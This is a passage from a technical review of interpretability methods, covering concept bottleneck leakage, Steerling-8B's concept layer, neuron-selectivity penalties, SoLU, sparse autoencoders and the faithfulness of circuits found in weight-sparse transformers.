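A test that only corrects concepts can miss a large bypass. Correct concepts raised the unrestricted model's accuracy from 79% to 93%, but the model still identified 75% of the species when given another bird's concepts. Minimizing mutual information reduced the bypass the most, to 19%, which is still well above the 2% of a model without a side channel.

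Debot and Marra argue that disentangling is neither sufficient nor necessary. A side channel that is independent of the concepts can still determine the answer through other information, and a copy of the concepts in the side channel is harmless if the predictor doesn't use it. Disentangling can also remove information the model needs. In the XOR example, the two helpful units carry only information about the concepts, so making them independent of the concepts would keep the linear predictor at 75% accuracy.

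Kalampalikis and colleagues instead switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so the model must often answer from the concepts alone. Higher dropout rates increased the concepts' measured share of predictive value, and corrections then improved accuracy more. Even with a dropout rate close to 1, the model matched an unrestricted network on the incomplete clothing data. Their main model scored 92.4% on that data. If the concepts allow at most 60% accuracy, turning off the side channel must change the label on at least 32% of the images, so the SIS cannot exceed 68%.

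On CelebA, Debot and Marra found that dropout improved independence less than their penalty did, and only up to the point where accuracy would have suffered. This is probably because dropout trains a model to work without the side channel but never rewards it for giving the same answer when the channel is available.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address the problem of outdated information. When a user corrects a bird's breast colour, an ordinary side channel keeps its old value, which may still reflect the wrong colour. Their model treats the concept scores and the side-channel units, which they call the residual, as jointly Gaussian. It predicts how they vary together for each image. For one concept and one residual unit, a correction moves the residual's mean to

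μ_r + (σ_rc / σ_cc) · (corrected score − μ_c)

where μ_c and μ_r are the predicted means, σ_cc is the concept's variance and σ_rc its covariance with the residual. If μ_c is −1, the corrected score 2, the variance 1 and the covariance 0.6, the residual rises by 1.8. With zero covariance, it stays where it was.

On bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts, this model identified 68.2% of species before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a residual. Setting all 22 concepts to their correct values raised accuracy above 90%. The Gaussian update alone did not guarantee this gain. In a version with 500 residual units instead of 20, corrections barely changed accuracy unless training included a further loss, which Marcou and colleagues adapted from Espinosa Zarlenga. They also warn that the covariance within a single image may be small, in which case a correction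 hardly moves the residual. Their accuracy curves use only correct concepts, so they don't show how far the model would follow false ones.

### The case for some leakage

The loss that Marcou and colleagues borrowed is the ordinary task loss, computed after setting every concept to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(prediction with all concepts corrected, y)

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes it as part of a broader argument that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. People can rarely list every concept that a task requires, so a model confined to the list will make avoidable mistakes and give incomplete explanations. In this view, leakage is benign if the model keeps the label information that the concepts lack, while the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites.

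On the same reduced set of 22 bird concepts, a non-leaky model identified 47.6% of the species, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with L_int, identified 73.3%. The larger model predicted the concepts almost as well (an AUC of 93.7 against 93.9, out of 100) and also gained from corrections. Several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections on this data when trained without L_int, but responded strongly when trained with it.

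Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training favours the simpler solution, which is to read a concept's true value from the unit where L_int always places it rather than learn to encode it again elsewhere. In support of this, a network trained with L_int but no concept loss became responsive to corrections, and the units chosen for the corrections came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8.

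To see which units matter most to the linear predictors, the paper also compares the five units with the largest weights for each species. The leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of these five units, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01.

The argument from accuracy is strong, because few people would want a model that gets half the birds wrong. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally readable, because it leaves out most of the 500 unlabelled units, whose small weights could together outweigh the five largest. The unlabelled units presumably account for most of the 25.7 points of extra accuracy, so someone who looks only at the named concepts would miss the deciding evidence for many birds. L_int is low whenever the corrected model answers correctly,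 whichever channel the answer came through. Benign leakage is therefore more useful to people who want to correct a model than to people who want to read its reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make models fragile when conditions change, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Named concepts in a language model

Guide Labs, an AI company, developed the eight-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier, which has a residual alongside its concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's announcement, describes about 33,000 known concepts, which are labeled in the training data, and about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. An automated system produced the concept list and labels by tagging passages of text, grouping similar tags, and training an annotator to apply the resulting concepts.

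The concept layer sits after the last transformer layer, just before the matrix that turns the hidden state h into a score, or logit, for each possible token. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, it rewrites h as

h = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1, and û is the same for the discovered concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the output matrix is linear, the logit for token y splits in the same way:

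logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the matrix row for that token. Because ε absorbs whatever the concepts miss, the split would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random.

Training makes the vectors meaningful by adding three structure losses to the task loss for predicting masked tokens. The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. The labels mark which concepts occur in a passage but not at which tokens, so the loss combines a concept's activations kₜ at the masked tokens into 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give a probability of 0.6. The reconstruction loss trains û to equal the part of h that the labelled concepts do not explain. The independence loss penalizes covariance between k̂ and û.

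Two further measures discourage bypasses. The model uses the true known concepts in place of its predictions early in training, then gradually less often, which limits how far the task loss can push extra information into the activations. Training also drops the residual at random, as Kalampalikis and colleagues do with their side channel.

Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for over 84% of the contribution to the logits on held-out text. Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but scores on multiple-choice benchmarks can stay nearly the same even when the model's probabilities change moderately.

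The 84% counts known and discovered concepts together, so known concepts could supply 60 of those 84 points or only 10. Because the reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones miss, they could account for most of the prediction without corresponding to anything a person would recognize. Measuring how much the model depends on concepts that people can name in advance would require removing the discovered concepts as well as the residual.

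Even if known concepts accounted for a large share of the output, that would describe only the last step of the computation. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. Earlier layers may retrieve "Paris" by some unknown route and write it into h. The concept layer then detects "French cities" in h, and that concept's vector adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". This contribution is real, since removing the vector would lower the logit by 3. But the concept may be active because the answer was already in h, just as a bird model might recognize the species before it fills in the attributes.

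The training does affect earlier layers, because they have to produce an h from which the concept layer can predict the labels. Guide Labs reports that the concept layer predicts them with an AUC of 96.2%. This shows that the concepts can be decoded from h, but not whether any earlier layer computes with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* doesn't claim that any does, and limits its guarantee to particular kinds of attribution.

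In a steering test, a user pushes the model toward a concept by adding a multiple α of the concept's vector K to the hidden representation while the model generates text. The immediate effect follows from the algebra, because the logit of each token y changes by α·K·W_y. Longer passages are more informative because the model has to continue from the words it has already chosen. If the text stays coherent and on topic, the vector probably matches its label. But an ordinary language model would also keep writing about France if someone made a few French place names more likely.

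To test whether the model reasons with a concept, one must change the concept before the layers that are supposed to use it. For example, one could replace France with Italy in a middle layer and check whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after those layers, so an edit there can affect them only through the words it causes the model to produce.

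## Penalties that make single neurons easier to read

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and labels for them. Some designers instead let the network learn its own concepts and train each neuron to respond to just one. People could then learn what the network represents by examining its neurons. But a neuron can become easier to interpret without the network relying on it, and the rest of the computation may become harder to interpret.

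### Why one neuron responds to several things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In one of the paper's experiments, a tiny network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

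Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if one feature has the value 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or 0.31. The reading along each of the other two directions is −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the feature that is present remains, at 0.69. This fails when two features that are not neighbours occur together. The result for each is then 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so the network sets both to zero. The result for the feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31, or 0.31, so it appears to be present when it isn't. These mistakes add little to the network's average error if features rarely occur together.

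In an MLP block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Superposition works against this alignment. In toy models that had to compute with their features, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations suggest a single meaning, but its weaker ones reflect a mixture of features.

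Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing the sum of the absolute activations, but the task loss rose. They expected a large increase in language models, where many features are extremely rare. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that mixed neurons don't prove superposition, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that noise or a sparsity penalty can also produce them.

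### Rewarding and penalizing class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers benefit from units that respond mainly to one class. They took a unit's average activation for each class and defined its class selectivity index as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the largest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean of the others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for cats, 0.3 for dogs, 0.2 for cars and 0.1 for ships. Then μ_rest is 0.2, and the index is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

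The training loss was

L = L_task − α · (average SI)

with the average taken within each layer and then across layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. With an average index of 0.35 and α = −1, for example, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss.

Penalizing selectivity improved test accuracy in ResNet18, a convolutional network, on a dataset with 200 classes. At α = −1, the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. ResNet20, trained on ten classes, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20.

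Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18 was only about 25% accurate. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently at zero. Leavitt and Morcos fixed this with a different activation function, but accuracy hardly recovered.

A network can satisfy a penalty on single units by moving the same information into combinations of them. Suppose two units have activations of (1.1, 1.0) for class A and (1.0, 1.1) for class B. Each unit has an index of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. But the first activation minus the second is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so the next layer can still separate the classes perfectly. The index needs non-negative values, so if we add 0.1 to both differences, they become 0.2 and 0, which gives the combination an index of 1.

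Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty had merely rotated the representation, penalized networks should be about as similar to unpenalized ones as to each other. They were less similar to unpenalized networks at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. This shows that the representation changed in some other way, but it doesn't show that selectivity fell.

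As a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty also reduced selectivity in linear combinations of units. But the maximum was always above the selectivity of the single units, and it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Some of the class information in those layers may merely have become less visible in single units.

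The selectivity index describes individual units and accuracy describes the whole network, so neither shows which units the output depends on. Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablating single units because a network can have several copies of something it needs. Their result also covers only class selectivity, which is one kind of readability. An edge detector that responds to every class is easy to describe, but its index is near zero. The experiment is therefore evidence against making units class-selective throughout a network, not against one-feature neurons in general. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, inhibiting their one-feature neurons to try to improve performance.

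### An activation function and the rescaling after it

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of language models instead of adding a loss term. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but one spread evenly across neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should favour features that each have a dedicated neuron.

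SoLU alone made neurons easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization step after it restored the lost performance. In a blinded test, raters saw text on which a neuron fired strongly and had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of neurons with SoLU and 35% without it. In a 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. For a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU, the success rate was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU versions.

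The raters judged activations before the extra normalization, but the rest of the model receives them afterwards. Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let the first feature send 4 to neuron 1 only, and the second send 1 to both neurons. To keep the example simple, the normalization only divides by the root mean square of the two values. (Real layer normalization also subtracts their mean.)

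| Features present | Input to the two neurons | After SoLU | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (4, 0) | (3.93, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Second only | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | (1, 1) |
| Both | (5, 1) | (4.91, 0.02) | (1.41, 0.01) |

After SoLU, the second feature activates neuron 1 about an eighth as strongly as the first does. After rescaling, it activates the neuron about 70% as strongly. A rater who sees only the strongest activations would conclude that neuron 1 responds to the first feature, although the next layer also receives a strong signal from the second. When both features are present, the second feature's signal almost disappears.

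Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used such hidden features. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations. This check was informal and not blinded. The recovery in performance also fits the suspicion, but normalization may have helped training in other ways.

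The ratings measured the readability of neurons alone, and only at their strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, especially for models trained so that strong activations have one meaning. They still considered SoLU useful because it let them understand neurons they had previously made little progress on, particularly in the first layers.

### Training a model together with autoencoders

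Researchers can also leave neurons mixed and try to make the features easier to extract. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder calculates how active each direction is, and its decoder adds the active directions to reconstruct the activations. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the number or size of the active directions. Researchers normally train the autoencoder on a model that has already been trained.

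In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2025) trained the autoencoders and the model together. They placed an autoencoder before and after each block of a four-layer model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They added the reconstruction and sparsity losses to the task loss, so the model learned activations that can each be reconstructed from a few directions. They divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activations because the model could otherwise reduce the error by shrinking the activations.

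After training, they discarded the autoencoders and fitted new ones, so that any improvement would come from the model's own weights. They then replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the rise in task loss. With about 50 active directions, the loss rose less at every layer than in a model trained normally, although the advantage at layer 3 was less reliable. It also rose less when they replaced the activations at all layers at once. The regularized models had a slightly lower task loss even before the replacement, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small text.

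This test measures what the output depends on, since it discards everything the autoencoder misses. But the model is tiny, and the test scores the directions as a group without showing that a person can understand any of them. Lai and Heimersheim note that a model could improve these scores by merging several features into one direction. They saw no sign of this while working with the features, but didn't report a systematic test.

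### Decisive units that the model can do without

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) combined penalties meant to make units readable with ablation tests. Each MLP unit in the 12-layer, 125-million-parameter language models combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Half the units compute A·B, which is high when both detectors are, and the other half compute A·(1 − B). To push each detector's value v toward 0 or 1, Oskin penalized v(1 − v), which is 0.25 at v = 0.5 and zero at either end.

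The penalty mostly produced detectors that ignored their input. Only 2% of those in the MLP blocks were both decisive and responsive to context. The average penalty explains why:

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's mean. A detector that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the others has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A detector stuck at 0 has no mean and no variance, so its penalty is zero as well. Oskin added a second penalty for any detector whose variance was below 0.003. The share of useful detectors rose to 25%, and perplexity on a word-prediction test (lower is better) fell from 240 to 144. When each unit could also learn how much of an ordinary activation function to mix in, the share reached 78%. This count depends on a threshold and can swing by tens of points between checkpoints, so Oskin reports it only at the end of training.

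The 78% figure covers only the detectors, so Oskin also ablated the units that compute A·B. Zeroing any one of them typically left the loss unchanged, but zeroing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats.

To find out why, Oskin removed one layer's group and restored its contribution along a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the effect, so many units there were near-copies. In two of the last layers, recovery took about 256 directions, so the computation was spread over many units. One direction accounted for 74–90% of the variation in the group's activations at every layer, but in the second-to-last layer it recovered only 3.7% of the effect, so choosing the important units by how strongly they fired would have picked the wrong ones.

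A further penalty, on correlations between detectors, reduced the copying. Before adding it, Oskin had to edit a median of 562 units to change how the model treated a concept. Afterward, editing one unit was enough and had far smaller side effects. However, the share of useful detectors fell to 62%. The edits also added a new vector to a unit's output, so they show that the unit fires in the right places, but not that the model relied on the unit's original output. All of these results come from single training runs.

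### Keeping only the strongest activations

A fixed rule can replace the penalty. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, and at each token the model keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Later normalization can't restore a suppressed signal here, because rescaling a zero leaves it at zero.

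The researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict where the neuron would fire. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same task loss and 66.7% for one with equally wide blocks. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the first ordinary model to match its loss.

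That score covers only the neurons themselves, but Korznikov and colleagues also tested what the output depends on. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Zeroing every MLP neuron except a chosen 11 preserved 95% of that probability, while zeroing only those 11 preserved 20%. Forcing a strongly negative value on a neuron that responds to hunger made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

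This is the best evidence here that the output depends on readable neurons, though only for simple predictions in a small model. The circuits are small partly because the design allows at most 40 MLP neurons to be active at each token, and they leave out the attention heads. The intervention also made the hunger neuron negative, which put the model in a state that cannot occur in normal use.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined a sparse neuron that promotes body parts after "own" with another that promotes expressions of time after "upon". Superposition predicts this mixing when a network has to fit many features into fewer neurons. *DUNE* (2026) instead splits a mixed neuron in a finished model into subunits that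 add up to the original. The split leaves the model's computation unchanged, so there is no training pressure that the model could satisfy in an unintended way.

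## Sparse weights and the circuits found in them

Keeping only the strongest activations limits how many neurons are active at once. But each neuron can still connect to every entry, or channel, of the residual stream, so tracing a prediction backwards means following thousands of weights at each step. Setting most weights to exactly zero removes most of those connections. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that this is a very straightforward way to ensure that features interact sparsely. It also rules out interference weights, which connect unrelated features only because a network in superposition stores them in overlapping directions.

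### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained such models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most are eight-layer transformers similar to GPT-2, and all were trained on Python code. The researchers used the ordinary next-token loss. To make the weights sparse, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix after every optimizer step and set the rest to zero.

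Suppose a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule keeps half of them, leaving 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. If the next training step changes these by −0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, they become 0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0, and the rule now keeps 0.8 and 0.3. Because a weight at zero can return, training determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

The models start dense, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. Activations have a milder limit, which keeps one in four at many places in the network. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights. In a toy language-modelling test, it gave a slightly higher loss than the fixed limit on weights at every level of sparsity.

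One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table that adjusts each possible next token's score based only on the current token. The table bypasses the sparse weights, but it is easy to understand because it mostly records how often one token follows another. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store those frequencies.

### Finding a circuit with a mask

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts that matter for 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

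The researchers measure a circuit's size in nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel that a block reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. So a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, they give each node i a number τᵢ. The node stays if τᵢ is positive. Otherwise they fix its activation at its mean over the training data, for every prompt and every position. The model's weights no longer change, and training adjusts only the τ values to minimize

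loss on the task + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The on-off decision has no useful gradient, because a small change in τᵢ usually changes nothing, so the training borrows the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers then take the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right continuation.

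The procedure also rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores in a final step, and it searches automatically over its settings, using 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The resulting circuit is therefore selected from many attempts to find a few nodes that give the right answers.

On average over the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar next-token loss. The circuits were also necessary, since ablating only them severely impaired performance.

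### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block computes two signals: a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of mark, and a quote classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Much later in the network, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so it attends to positions where the detector signal is strong. Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. The softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

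The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the network and the two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre. Gao and colleagues also tested part of the description in the unpruned model. Replacing the query with a constant on all the training text raised the next-token loss by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing the query.

### A prediction about long lists

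Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. In the circuit, an attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and its value channel responds to opening brackets. The head's output is therefore the share of those tokens that are opening brackets. A later head checks whether this share is high enough to indicate a nested list.

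Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the length of the list. A flat list of 10 tokens with one opening bracket averages 0.1, and a nested list of 10 tokens with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if a long first row extends the nested list to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and it is misclassified as flat.

From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that the unpruned model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. The errors closely followed the activation of the channel that holds the average. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. These results are the best evidence in the paper that a circuit matches what the unpruned model computes, because the mistakes occurred in that model and on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

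Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, possibly because they compute the same kind of average. But a model could fail on long inputs for many reasons, so the failure alone is weak evidence for the circuit. The match with one channel's activation is more specific evidence.

The description of this circuit is also simplified. The researchers selected parts of it by hand, merged some redundant components by rescaling others, and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, and chose those tasks because the circuits looked simple. They could only partially interpret the computation in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

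### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights gives smaller circuits but a higher next-token loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss, because more possible connections are available. However, Barez and colleagues note that it remains difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

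A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, in large part because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the chip units built for dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common AI chip, those units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that models like theirs will never match the most capable dense ones.

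They therefore tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations from one model to the other. In one test, they changed the quote classifier in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second test, on predicting a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they show that a readable unit in a sparse model can correspond to something that affects a dense model's output.

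### Circuits that the full model does not use

Because training selects the nodes, a circuit can perform a task well without showing how the full model does it. Earlier researchers had found masks that made untrained image networks with random weights perform well. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens when weight-sparse transformers are pruned.

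Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories, with 1 in 64 to 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and pruned them on three English-language tasks. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" after a name and choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

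But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a prompt with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods,", and "when" after one with a female name. Nobody trained the model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word a typical probability above 0.95. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which took about 10 nodes, and Drori finds this somewhat reassuring. The model presumably already distinguished male from female names, and the mask only had to connect that distinction to two arbitrary words. The prompts used just ten names, so the mask had little else to handle.

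A circuit for the real pronoun task left out an important step. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

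Some nodes also functioned differently in the full model than in the circuit, so an accurate description of their role in the circuit would be wrong for the full model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node was negative for female names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. Another node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

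Drori's last test changed the prompts. A typical sentence in the two-name task is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods give "him" in this example, but if Peter replaces Mia, the first still gives "him" while the second gives "her".

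The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying only on the second name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. As with the two channels that both equalled x, the two methods were indistinguishable on the training inputs, and the search for a small circuit often ended with the wrong method.

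These tests do not apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues described. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means (mean ablation). A commenter on the post generally found the opposite. Drori later suspected that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. Drori's models were also smaller than those of Gao and colleagues, who had checked their circuits in ways that could have revealed such failures. Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

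### How normalization helps a small circuit

Drori identified one reason so few nodes can be enough. Removing most nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the normalization before the output amplifies what remains.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 0.3 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 3. The rest of the network adds a component of size 4 in other directions. The vector's length is then 5, and dividing by it leaves 3/5, or 0.6, in the right direction. Now keep one of the ten nodes and almost nothing else:

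| | Right direction | Other directions | Divide by | Result in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| One node, ordinary rescaling | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| One node, original scale | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.06 |

With ordinary rescaling, the single node seems to do the task better than the full model, although it supplied only a tenth of the original signal. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem with SoLU, where normalization amplified signals that the activation function had shrunk.

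To prevent this, Drori recorded the full model's scale on each input and reused it in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. Drori had chosen one set of pruning settings for each model and task, so an unlucky choice may explain the difference. Fixing the scale removes one way for a small circuit to reach a low loss without being faithful, but it does not guarantee that the circuit is faithful.

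### Describing weights one at a time

Researchers can also test a sparse model without extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact, to see whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters.

For each weight, they found the passages where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters. One successful function returned true when the current token was "import" or "from".

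They tested a function by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the function was true, and separately only where it was false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves the loss 0.0002 above the original, those positions recover 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above the original, those positions recover 10%. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a function needs at least 0.75 to pass. It must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that is always true would pass.

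The "robust" column in this table counts only weights whose functions passed reliably over ten more samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

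The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights in the MLP blocks. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. The sparse one had about six times as many robustly interpretable weights. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

This test gives better evidence than circuit size that sparse training changes the computation, because a function has to predict the weight's effect on text that the language model was not shown, and the result doesn't depend on finding a combination of removed nodes that happens to work. The test also gives more detail than a neuron's label. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of different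 lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

Still, most nonzero weights had no robust description. Among the weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter had one. The true share may be higher, because the functions can check only nearby tokens and cannot express something like "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters is different from knowing what it computes. A list of these descriptions doesn't explain how the weights work together to produce an answer.

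### Fewer weights, but just as many nodes

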